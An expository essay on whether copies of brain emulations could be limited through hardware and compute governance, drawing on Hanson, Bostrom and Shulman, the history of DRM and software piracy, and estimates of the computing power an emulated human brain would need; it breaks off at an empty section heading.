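# Controlling the copying of brain emulations through hardware and compute governance

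## Brain emulations and the proposal to limit copies through hardware

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Older writing often calls it an upload. Nobody has made one of a human being. If someone eventually does, anyone with the file and suitable computers will be able to run multiple copies, as with any other program. Several authors have argued that a society with emulations would have to restrict this. One option is a copy cap, a legal limit on how many copies of one mind, or of all minds together, may run at once. Files are easy to duplicate and hide, but computers are bulkier, cost money and draw power, so hardware is an obvious place to try to enforce a limit.

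### Emulations, mind files and running copies

"Emulation" has a narrower meaning than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original system, by whatever means. An emulation does so by reproducing the original's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can write in the diarist's style, but if a user asks about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

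To build an emulation, researchers would record activity in the living brain, then preserve the brain chemically, slice it, image the slices, trace the wiring and fit a model to all these data. They would not need to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compares the process to porting software, where a programmer who knows the old machine's language can move a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works.

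The product would be a mind file, the stored data from which a computer can start the emulation. A mind file does nothing until someone runs it. A running copy is one emulation that a computer is running at a given time, so two simultaneous runs of the same mind file count as two running copies. They start out identical and diverge as their experiences differ. A backup is a mind file kept in storage in case something destroys the original.

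Fruit flies already illustrate the difference on a small scale. In 2026 the HHMI Janelia research campus and Google released a wiring map of a male fly's nervous system, and within weeks members of the public had connected it to Doom, Minecraft and a robot (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). A hobbyist's page, *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), documents a simulation of all 166,700 neurons that ran 1.46 times faster than real time on a home computer with a consumer graphics card. Nobody is in a position to count how many times this one file has been run. Mineault stresses that none of this amounts to uploading a fly, because the map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength and timing, and most of the demonstrations did not really close the loop from sensation to movement.

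Serious work on emulation has not advanced much beyond the fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons that steers a simulated body towards food, stops to groom and then eats, though the company concedes that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one had yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The largest piece of human brain tissue mapped down to the synapse is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which researchers had fully proofread 104 of some 16,000 cells. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* says that a synaptic map of a whole human brain is far beyond current technical and economic means, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative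 aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports similar doubts about a plan to train a brain model on five years of new data. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, estimated in May 2026 that full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish could take three to eight years and a human one probably a few decades. These estimates could change, since the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from roughly $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, partly because AI now does much of the tracing.

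### Hanson's wage argument

The best-known economic reason for worrying about copies comes from Hanson's 1994 essay. Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and has no particular wish for more entities like herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She might reasonably agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends largely on what it can earn. The copy needs no childhood or law school and can start work at once. If wages are high enough, it can even begin life with a loan that covers the price of its own hardware.

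Hanson gives no formula, but the condition is simple enough to write down. Let *w* be the yearly wage, *m* the lowest yearly income that a copy would accept, and *c* the yearly repayment on its hardware. Making another copy pays as long as

*w* > *m* + *c*

Each copy adds a lawyer to the market, which lowers *w*. Copying stops when *w* falls to about *m* + *c*. The relevant *m* is that of the least demanding competent upload, because copies of a handful of such people can fill the whole trade. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers rises, and a large share of those still working are copies of one person.

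In the next stage, *m* itself falls. Uploads who are content with little make more copies than uploads who want comfort, and the copies inherit their values almost exactly. Lenders speed this up by seeking out the candidates most likely to repay. Hanson expects selection over many rounds of copying to eliminate any spending that does not pay for itself in productivity, which brings incomes close to subsistence. For an emulation, subsistence is mostly hardware and power. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2020) write that if production of minds and hardware continues until wages equal marginal cost, wages will fall toward a "machine subsistence" level on which a human being might be unable to live.

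Hanson lists several factors that seem likely to slow the fall in wages without preventing it. New workers take time to learn a job from colleagues, early uploads would lack good bodies, and a profession full of near-identical people may be short of ideas. A family of copies might also agree to limit its own numbers to keep its wages up, a kind of private copy cap, but this would work only if no comparable upload outside the family were willing to work for less.

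The essay also assumes that emulation arrives before human-level AI. Human emulation is probably decades away, so AI now looks more likely to come first, and Hanson accepts that many of the predicted consequences may no longer follow once AI can compete on hardware costs. The mechanism would still apply, however. Shulman and Bostrom extend it to digital minds in general, including emulations, and cheap AI labour would lower an emulated lawyer's wage whether or not anyone copied her.

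Hanson did not conclude that governments should cap copies. He expects total wealth to rise even as wages fall, and he would rather tax copies than forbid them. In the essay, he also gave an early warning about enforcement. A ban in one country would leave the technology to another, and even a world government might face covert copying hidden by cryptography.

### Votes, welfare and consent

Other reasons for regulation have less to do with wages. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) list many claims that they describe as tentative. Several concern what they call the industrial character of digital reproduction.

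Copying emulations creates a problem for voting. If someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate their production. A candidate trailing by a million votes would need a million and one copies with the right to vote to win, and would need them only on polling day.

Bostrom and Shulman's point about the safety net is mostly about speed. Suppose a state pays ten million people a basic income of $20,000 a year, costing $200 billion. If 90 million emulations join the rolls and the budget stays the same, everyone gets $2,000, which might be enough for an emulation to live on but not a human. A human population could in principle also outgrow its welfare system, but that would take generations, and a legislature would have time to respond. Because emulations can be copied quickly, Bostrom and Shulman argue,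 their reproduction has to be restricted in the short run.

The remaining reasons concern the copies themselves. Firms and states that create minds for profit may lack a parent's sympathy for them, and could produce minds whose lives are not worth having. Someone could also copy a mind without its consent, then imprison or mistreat it unseen inside a computer. Hanson raised the same fear in 1994, warning that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, the result might be millions of enslaved duplicates. Bostrom and Shulman write that software piracy of this kind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. These arguments have full force only if emulations have experiences that matter morally. Bostrom and Shulman think that sufficiently faithful emulations would be conscious, and that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. Many people will reject one or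 both claims, but it would be risky for a legislature to assume they are false.

Any limit on copying looks like a limit on having children, and emulations would be so similar to humans that the difference between silicon and tissue is a poor reason to treat them worse. Shulman and Bostrom respond by asking what rules people would accept for themselves. If anyone could pour garden debris into a reactor and produce a baby every few minutes, most societies would presumably require reproductive permits or a bond large enough to support the child. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions might require the original to share a single vote with the duplicates.

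These examples suggest that many concerns about copying can be addressed without a numerical cap. A shared vote removes the incentive to copy for elections, a bond protects the welfare budget, and a tax can compensate workers who lose out. All these measures require someone to know that a copy exists. Involuntary copying is even harder to address, because the offender does not intend to post a bond or register the copy, and the victim may be unable to call for help.

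In their most far-reaching proposition, Bostrom and Shulman hold that public authority has to extend to activity inside every machine "capable of housing such minds", and they explicitly include the monitoring of privately owned computers. The objections to this are serious and need separate treatment. The number of machines covered depends on how much computing power an emulation needs. The Allen Institute expects a human emulation to need something like an entire data centre, in which case the proposition would affect few private individuals at first. It would affect almost everyone if a later emulation ran on a desktop machine, as the fly's wiring map already does.

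### What a rule could limit

"Limiting copies" can refer to several quantities, and a rule that controls one of them may leave the others free.

A limit on stored mind files would address theft most directly, since every illicit copy starts from a file. But it would also limit backups, which Hanson describes as a route to near-immortality for those who can afford them, so emulations would have strong reasons to resist it. It would do nothing about the effects of copying on wages or votes, because one lawful file is enough to start a million running copies.

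The number of running copies is the relevant measure for elections and per-head welfare payments, but it is a weak measure of labour because emulations can run at different speeds. A thousand copies running at ten times human speed do ten thousand years of thinking in a calendar year, yet they comply with a cap of one thousand copies. Ten emulations can also take turns on a machine built for one, each at a tenth of normal speed. A regulator counting copies would count ten, though together they use no more hardware than one.

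A speed limit would close the first gap. On its own, it would restrain owners very little, because an owner who is not allowed to speed up one copy can start another.

Total computing capacity, or compute, roughly measures copies and speed together. Shulman and Bostrom cite later work by Hanson suggesting that doubling an emulation's speed would at first require close to double the hardware. A fixed limit on compute would then allow ten copies at normal speed or one at ten times normal speed, and would bound the total labour supply either way. But the limit would also restrict weather forecasting, AI systems and everything else that uses the same machines, and it would allow more emulation whenever a programmer found a way to run a brain with less compute. It also would not stop someone from copying a mind without consent while staying within the limit.

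### From chip factory to running copy

Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The most relevant hardware is the AI chip, a processor built for large parallel calculations, such as the graphics processors Nvidia sells to data centres. Below, the "operator" is whoever runs the hardware, and the "verifier", which might be a regulator or a treaty body, checks that the operator follows the rules.

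Before an emulation can run, a factory has to make the chips, someone has to buy and install them, usually in a data centre, and an operator has to load and start the program. A verifier could intervene at any of these stages.

| Link | Mechanism | How it would work | What it could limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and sale | Chip registry | An official record shows who owns each controlled chip and where it is | Total compute |
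| Data centre | Site licence and inspection | Large sites need permission to operate, and the verifier looks for sites that lack it | Total compute |
| Data centre | Metering | The chip counts its own computation in a way the operator cannot falsify | Total compute |
| Data centre | Compute licence | The chip checks a signed permission for a set amount or period of computation | Total compute |
| Program | Attestation | The chip signs a statement about its identity and the software loaded on it | Which programs run |
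| Program | Workload classification | The verifier infers the kind of program from outside signals such as power use | Whether emulations run at all |
| Running copy | Replay | The verifier runs a recorded computation again to check that it gave the reported output | Number and speed of copies |
| Running copy | Zero-knowledge proof | The operator proves cryptographically that a statement about the copies is true and reveals nothing else | Number and speed of copies |
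| Running copy | Copy protection in the mind | The emulation's own software refuses to run without authorisation | Running copies of that mind |

The mechanisms near the top of the table are the least intrusive and the least precise. A registry entry records a chip's location and owner, but not whether the chip is running an emulation or ordinary software. Mechanisms near the bottom come closer to counting copies, but they require the verifier to learn something about the program, which may be a person's mind.

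They also depend on the links above them. A chip can sign a truthful statement about its own software without revealing a second chip in another building. Unregistered compute, meaning hardware that can run emulations but is missing from the registry, sends no meter readings or attestations. Stored mind files also escape most of the chain, because they can sit on ordinary disks and involve no AI chip until someone runs them.

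## What copy protection for films, games and software achieved

Most hardware rules don't cover stored mind files, so an alternative is to protect the file itself, either by preventing copying or by making copies useless without permission. Film studios, broadcasters, game companies and software firms have been trying to do this with their own products since the 1980s, and their record is a reasonable guide to how well the same methods could protect a mind file.

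### How digital rights management works

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology meant to control what people do with a file after they receive it. Usually anyone can copy the file, but its contents are encrypted and only an approved player can get the key. The security engineer Ross Anderson (2020), in *Copyright and DRM*, describes how this worked in Microsoft's Windows Media Player. A shop encrypted each song with a content key and put it on its server. To play the song, the customer needed a licence, which a separate server encrypted so that only that customer's player could open it. The licence contained what the player needed to recover the content key, along with rules that Microsoft relied on the player to enforce, such as how often the customer could play the song or whether they could burn it to a CD.

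Digital rights management (DRM) is harder than ordinary encryption, which only has to keep a message from outsiders. A player must decrypt a song to play it, so DRM has to hide the key from a customer who owns the player and can study it for as long as they like. Sellers have therefore tended to move keys out of ordinary software and into smartcards, consoles or protected areas of a processor called trusted execution environments.

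Sellers also assume that some keys will leak, so most systems include revocation, a way to cut off a compromised key without disturbing other customers. Satellite television offers a neat example. Each subscriber had a smartcard that supplied the keys for unscrambling the picture. One system, Eurocrypt, treated the cards as the leaves of a binary tree. Every branching point had its own key, and each card knew the keys on the path from its own leaf up to the master key. To cut off one card, the broadcaster replaced every key on that card's path and sent out the new ones encrypted under keys that the card did not have. A tree with *N* cards has about log₂ *N* levels, and each level needs at most two messages, so the whole operation takes about

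2 log₂ *N* messages

For ten million subscribers this comes to just under 50, which matches Anderson's figure. Broadcasters could send only about ten such messages a second, so contacting every card individually would have taken more than eleven days.

Revocation helps only when the broadcaster knows which key has leaked, and it did not stop pirates from copying the next card. New cards cost several dollars each, and clones were on sale within months. By the middle of 1995, Sky TV in Britain was losing 5 percent of its revenue to pirate cards, most of which came by mail order from Dublin because the industry had lost a lawsuit in Ireland. Broadcasters eventually brought the problem under control through better cards, new European law and relentless prosecution. It probably also helped that much of what they sold was live, because a pirate whose cards stopped working had to supply new ones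 quickly or lose customers.

The law provides the last layer of protection. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, as well as making or selling tools to do so. European directives contain similar rules. Anderson complains that companies have used such laws to stop people from refilling printer cartridges and repairing their own devices. It is unclear whether section 1201 would cover a mind file, because copyright protects works that somebody has authored, and nobody authored the wiring of a person's brain. A legislature would probably have to create a separate offence of stealing a mind or running one without consent.

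### DVDs, Blu-ray, consoles and licence servers

When the electronics industry introduced the DVD in 1996, Hollywood refused to release its best films on it without copy protection. The industry added an encryption scheme, the Content Scrambling System, at the last minute. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, released software that decrypted the discs. Studio lawyers won injunctions against people who put the program online, and others then reposted it abroad and printed it on T-shirts. Norway prosecuted Johansen, and an appeal court acquitted him in 2003.

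People with little interest in piracy also helped to weaken the controls on DVDs. The open-source operating system Linux had no approved DVD player, so its users had to break the encryption or switch to another system to watch their discs. Manufacturers also had a reason to weaken the controls, because customers preferred players that let them turn off region codes, which were supposed to stop discs from playing in other parts of the world. According to Anderson, every manufacturer therefore wanted to sell the second most insecure player, which would please buyers while Hollywood's lawyers pursued the maker of the most insecure one. Chip makers could be similarly tempted to weaken copy controls that governments required but customers disliked.

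None of this ruined the studios. By 2008 Disney was making most of its money from DVD sales.

Blu-ray, the DVD's successor, has a stronger scheme called the Advanced Access Content System. Licensed players have their own keys, and each new disc can exclude players whose keys have leaked. In April 2007, after keys had appeared online, the licensing body revoked the keys of some PC player programs, and users had to install updates before they could watch new releases. A replacement key was circulating by May, before the first discs that depended on it reached the shops. Revocation stopped compromised players from working with new discs, as its designers intended, but it could not protect films that people had already decrypted. The disc lost its importance more because of broadband than because of copying.

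Games are harder to copy on consoles, because one manufacturer controls the whole machine and it runs only programs that carry an approved digital signature. Manufacturers often sell the console cheaply and earn the money back on games, so they have a strong motive to keep control. A hardware flaw can still defeat the protection. In 2018 researchers disclosed one in the Nvidia processor inside the Nintendo Switch. The flaw was in permanent memory, so Nintendo could not fix it with a software update, and millions of consoles already sold stayed vulnerable. Nintendo changed later units and pursued the sellers of circumvention devices. In 2022 a US court imposed a 40-month prison sentence on a member of a group that sold such devices.

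The closest precedent for a copy cap comes from office software. From 1988, some vendors used a licence server, a machine on the customer's own network that each copy of a program had to contact. If a company bought the right to run the program on up to 20 machines at once, the server would block it from running on a twenty-first. The limit applied only to running copies, so customers could store as many as they liked. *Copyright and Privacy Protection*, Anderson's chapter on the subject in an earlier edition of the same book, says that a determined customer could still alter the program to skip the licence check. However, the servers were often adequate when combined with the threat of legal action.

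They seem to have worked because the customers were companies. A company is easy to find and has money to lose, and its employees may report it, especially if the software industry offers a reward. Companies also need updates and technical support. A commercial data centre that hosted emulations would be in much the same position. A criminal group or a hostile government would not be, and would be unlikely to install the licence server at all.

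The law also limited what a vendor could do to a customer who broke the terms. In 1993 a software company director in Scunthorpe, England, was convicted of a crime after using a lock in the program to deny a customer access to its data and so enforce payment of a disputed invoice. A vendor that used this kind of lock on an emulation would be suspending a person.

### The darknet argument

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, offers an explanation of why these protections kept failing. It uses the word "darknet" for all the ways people share files, from internet services to discs passed between friends. The paper starts from three assumptions: some fraction of users will be able to get any widely distributed item in a form they can copy, people will copy items if they can and if the items interest them, and fast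 connections link those people to one another.

If these assumptions hold, one unprotected copy can supply everyone. The seller has to defeat every customer, whereas the people who want free copies need only one customer to succeed. Suppose that *n* people buy a film and that each independently has a probability *p* of extracting and sharing an unprotected copy. The chance of at least one leak is

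1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of a million buyers has a one in 100,000 chance of defeating the protection and leaking the film, the chance of at least one leak is above 99.99 percent. Making the protection ten times harder to defeat still leaves a 63 percent chance of a leak, and once a copy leaks, the protection does not affect anyone who downloads it. The protection is weaker still if a method that defeats one player works on all of them, which Biddle and colleagues call "break once, break everywhere".

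"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" argues that the value of copy protection depends on how well the darknet, the networks people use to share copied files, works. If people can share only within small, isolated circles, even weak protection is highly effective, because a leak in one circle does not reach the next. If everyone can get every leaked file instantly, even sophisticated protection fails. Real darknets fall somewhere in between, and the paper lists five things they need: a way to put files in, a network to carry them, storage, a way to search, and devices that can play them.

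Copyright owners had the most success against the search function of file-sharing networks. Napster, which launched in 1999, left music files on its users' computers but kept a central index of who had which song, and lawsuits closed it by 2002. Later networks had no central index, so the music industry sued individuals. In 2007 a jury in Minnesota ordered a 30-year-old woman to pay $9,250 for each of 24 songs, or $222,000 in total. Biddle and colleagues had predicted that if the law shut down the global networks, people would go back to sharing with friends, whose circles overlap enough for popular files to spread anyway. They advised sellers to compete on convenience and price, because a protected song is less useful than a pirated one and stronger protection can drive customers away.

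### Streaming and online games

This advice has held up well. Music and film companies moved to subscription services that made paying easier than copying, and Anderson regards the fight over copyright as essentially settled by 2010. DRM is still in use, and since 2017 web browsers have needed to license a Google component to show Netflix. A streaming service controls the subscription, but it has to send the whole film to the viewer, so films still turn up on file-sharing networks, as expected from the darknet argument.

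Online games are different because the company runs an essential part of the game's logic on its own servers, so it can give away the program that runs on the player's machine. Someone who copies that program lacks the rest of the game and cannot easily start a rival version. Players still cheat, often by exploiting information that the server has to send to their machines. Much business software now also runs on the seller's servers. Customers who rent it over the internet never receive the program, so they cannot keep an old version or use it offline. Anderson writes that copy protection is no longer a problem for software sold this way.

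An emulation could work under a similar arrangement. A law firm that hired an emulated lawyer would send documents and receive advice without needing the mind file. Dishonest staff might misuse the advice, but they could not run a second copy of the lawyer. This would be much safer than selling mind files to customers and relying on DRM to stop them from copying the files.

Keeping an emulation's file on a company's servers protects the company against copying by its customers, but it does not protect the public or the emulation from the company. In the copyright disputes, the company wanted to prevent copying. Under a copy cap, the company may be the one breaking the rules, because it has the file, the hardware and a financial reason to run more copies than the law allows. Anyone enforcing a cap would need evidence of what happens inside the data centre.

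Data stored on servers can also leak. In the 1990s someone bought a second-hand PC and found a pay-TV operator's complete subscriber management system on its hard disk, including the master keys. Enthusiasts soon wrote software that replaced the operator's smartcards. An emulation company that was equally careless with an old disk could let a stranger obtain a copy of an emulated person.

### What changes when the file is a mind

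The darknet argument applies to things that sellers distribute to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. Biddle and colleagues explicitly exclude personal secrets, which few people hold. A mind file might belong in either category. If five secure sites hold copies and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5 percent. With a thousand such sites, a leak is almost certain. Backups increase the number of sites. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of a society of emulations ("ems"), expects that ems could afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own experience. They would want to keep some of these copies far apart in case of fire or war, and a thief could steal one from any of the locations.

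A leaked mind file would also remain usable. A broadcaster can make a stolen card worthless by changing its keys, but there is no comparable way to cancel a mind file once somebody has decrypted it. Although some of the person's professional knowledge would go out of date, the file would still be a complete person, and falling hardware prices would make it cheaper to run each year.

The main difference in the regulator's favour lies in the fifth item on the darknet list, the devices. Almost everyone who downloads a film already owns something that will play it, and playing it costs next to nothing. A mind file needs suitable hardware for every hour that it runs. Running *k* copies for *t* hours each at a cost of *h* dollars an hour costs

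*k* × *t* × *h*

If, for illustration, running one emulation cost $10 an hour, a pirate would need almost $88 million to run a thousand copies for a year. Even if a million people downloaded the stolen file, possibly none of them could start it.

The cost deters pirates only if they have to pay it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that much depends on whether owners can enforce their property rights in processor time. If they can, emulation looks comparatively safe. If attackers can easily take over other people's computers, they could run stolen emulations on them, and Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would then be more likely to destabilise international politics. Limiting copies therefore depends partly on ordinary computer security, even on machines that no emulation company owns.

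### Piracy for profit, and people who want to be copied

Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft, because it could lead to torture, slavery, the exposure of their secrets and the loss of what they had invested in themselves. He also thinks there would be many ways to prevent it, and that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves.

The argument about profit follows from the wage condition in Hanson's 1994 essay. Under that condition, unrestricted copying drives yearly pay down to about *m* + *c*, where *m* is a copy's minimum income and *c* is its hardware cost. A slave owner pays *c* but keeps *m*, so slavery gains the owner at most about *m*, which competition makes small. If *c* is $10,000 and *m* is $2,000, the owner gains at most about $2,000 a year from each copy, before the expense of hiding it.

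This reasoning is much weaker where a copy cap exists, since one purpose of a cap is to stop wages from falling so far. Suppose that a cap keeps the wage at $60,000. An illegal copy on the same hardware then brings in $50,000 a year more than it costs to run. The better the cap works for lawful emulations, the more a pirate can earn by breaking it and afford to spend on hidden hardware. Some people would also have motives other than profit. Someone who wanted to extract a secret or torture an enemy might need only one copy for a short time, and neither low wages nor high hardware costs would do much to prevent that.

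Public attitudes would probably help protect emulations more than they helped protect music. Many people who would never steal a CD saw little wrong with downloading one, but Hanson expects mind theft to provoke great moral outrage and even lead to charities devoted to fighting it. Unlike a film, a stolen emulation might also refuse to work or tell customers that it had been kidnapped, if its captor let it communicate with anyone. *Secure homes for digital people* (Christiano, 2021) proposes a stronger defence, using cryptography to prevent unauthorised duplication even by someone who had the code, though this would take a very large amount of computation with current methods.

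All these defences assume that the person objects to being copied. Hanson expects some ems to let anyone copy and run them. Others might sell their mind file to an unlicensed operator for a share of the earnings. The copies would remember making the deal and might be content to work and keep quiet. A person might also want a thousand copies for companionship, for influence or to finish a life's work. DRM has always depended on an owner who wants to restrict copying. If the person and the operator both want more copies, nobody with access to the file has any reason to protect it, and encryption that the person controls will not enforce a public limit on copying.

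Protecting mind files would still be worthwhile. Encryption, few storage sites and renting out an emulation's work without handing over the file would make theft rarer, and each year that theft is delayed matters to a possible victim. But a single leak can defeat file protection permanently, and protection does little to limit copying that the emulation consents to. A cap on the number of running copies would therefore have to be enforced mainly through hardware. Hanson is doubtful about this too, arguing that strong global coordination could regulate copying but would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. The amount of surveillance needed depends on how many of the world's computers could run an emulation at a useful speed.

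## How much computing one emulated mind needs

Nobody knows how much computing power a human emulation would need. Published estimates range from about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of one AI chip, to figures that no foreseeable computer could reach. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how much biological detail a program must reproduce to think and remember as the original person did.

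### Estimates by level of detail

The simplest models treat a neuron as a single point that adds up incoming signals and fires a short electrical pulse, called a spike, when the total passes a threshold. More detailed models divide each neuron into small sections called compartments, each with its own voltage, and may also track the chemistry inside them. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power needed at each level of detail by multiplying the number of things the program tracks by the operations per update and the updates per second. At the electrical level, 10¹⁵ compartments, each updated 10,000 times a second with 1,000 operations per update, require 10²² floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s).

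| Level of detail | What the program tracks | FLOP/s at human speed | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of 100 million groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Spiking network | 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical state of 10¹⁵ compartments | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Metabolome | 100 small molecules in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
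| Proteome | 1,000 proteins and small molecules in each | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| Protein states | Ten states for each protein | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| Protein locations | 100 states or locations for each protein | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

These figures cover only the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought a convincing virtual world would need several hundred trillion FLOP/s more, which is negligible compared with 10¹⁸ FLOP/s but a sizeable addition to 10¹⁵.

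It is unclear which row is right. A later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford used detailed electrophysiology as its central estimate, following the consensus at the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap, and allowed for an error of about one level. Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle the question.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives much lower figures. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. The method based on the brain's known mechanisms gave a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10 percent.

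However, Carlsmith asked how much computing power is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, by any method. A program can draft contracts as well as a particular lawyer without having her memories or character, so it can take shortcuts that an emulation of her cannot. Carlsmith's range is therefore a better guide to the hardware a competing AI would need. For emulations, it is probably best to treat it as an optimistic case.

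The newest estimates come from Zanichelli and colleagues, who calculated the computing needed to run two models of a human brain. One uses point neurons, and the other gives each neuron five compartments and lets its synapses, the connections between neurons, strengthen or weaken briefly with use. They expect a human brain to need a large cluster, but one within the range of systems such as xAI's Colossus, whose first 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Both models leave out lasting changes to synapses, so an emulation built on them could not form new memories. This would limit its commercial value in jobs such as law, where it would have to remember client meetings, so a useful emulation would presumably need more computing.

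### The largest brain simulations

Existing simulations provide a check on these estimates, although none reproduces a particular individual's brain. Small networks now run faster than real time. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) used four chips to simulate a patch of cortex with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses at 22.7 times real-time speed, a record for this benchmark.

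Larger networks run much more slowly. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran a model of the macaque visual cortex with 4.1 million neurons on 32 graphics processors, about 15 times slower than real time. A Chinese model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses used 14,012 graphics processors. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a model with the same number of neurons and 100 trillion synapses, which ran on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The paper reports how efficiently the model used the machine but not its speed relative to real time.

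All these models use point neurons. The most ambitious detailed simulation is of a mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, each divided into hundreds of compartments. GeekWire reported in November 2025 that Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated performance of 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for this work, so a simulated second took about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. A human brain has roughly 9,000 times as many neurons, which suggests it would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the same level of detail. This extrapolation is crude, since many human neurons are small and simple, but it falls between the roadmap's figures for spiking networks and electrophysiology. The mouse model omits the brain's ability to rewire itself.

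### Memory and the movement of data

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing speed to be a more serious obstacle than memory. Processing speed has since improved much faster than memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak chip speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the bandwidth of links between chips by a factor of 1.4. They think the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammalian brains are now memory capacity and the links between chips.

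Feng and colleagues' program sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, roughly 1 percent of the combined peak of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ for the nodes it ran on. When a neuron fires, the computer looks up connections scattered across memory and does only a little arithmetic on each, so processors spend much of their time waiting for data. The whole-brain model would not fit on fewer than 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2,650 terabytes of memory.

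An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the 8,000 terabytes in the roadmap's spiking model would fill 100,000 of them. Reading all of it 1,000 times a second would take the memory bandwidth of more than two million chips. A better, event-driven program would update a synapse only when a spike arrives. Human neurons often average between 0.5 and 4 spikes a second, so this could reduce memory traffic by a factor of roughly 250 to 2,000, though keeping track of the spikes would offset some of the reduction.

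Computing power can also be measured by communication. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, by the research group AI Impacts, estimates that the brain passes signals along 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ connections per second, which was between one and thirty times the supercomputer record at the time. Most existing regulatory thresholds count arithmetic, and a rule written only in FLOP/s could miss some of the most suitable hardware. The chips that Schöfmann and colleagues used, for example, have memory beside every processing core, and such chips may run emulations better than one would expect from their FLOP/s rating.

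### The number of copies and their speed

For a given stock of hardware, the number of running copies is

*N* = *C* × *u* / (*c* × *s*)

*C* is the installed computing power in FLOP/s, *u* is the share of it that does useful work for emulations, *c* is the FLOP/s that one mind needs at human speed, and *s* is the speed-up, so that *s* = 10 means ten times human speed. (This *c* is different from the hardware cost in Hanson's wage condition.)

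A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a *C* of 10²⁰. If *u* is 10 percent and a mind needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the cluster can run ten copies at human speed, one copy at ten times human speed, or 100 copies at a tenth of human speed. In each case, the copies together do ten years of thinking per calendar year.

The formula counts only arithmetic, and memory is a separate limit. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that a faster emulation needs more computing power but roughly the same memory. Slowing a copy down therefore reduces the computing power it needs but not the memory, unless the operator keeps moving it to and from a disk.

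Limited memory can make fast copies more attractive than numerous ones. Suppose a mind needs only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 50 terabytes, as in the roadmap's population model. The formula would allow 10,000 copies on the cluster at human speed, but the cluster's 8,000 terabytes of fast memory would hold only 160. The owner could use the remaining computing power by running those 160 copies about 60 times faster. A legal cap of 160 copies would not restrict the owner any further.

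The speed of one copy is limited because its chips have to exchange spikes at every step, and adding chips increases the time spent on communication. When Schöfmann and colleagues went from four chips to eight, their simulation slowed from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times real time. Human-scale simulations with published speeds still run far slower than real time, so a human emulation running at many times human speed remains speculative.

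### Chips, power and cost

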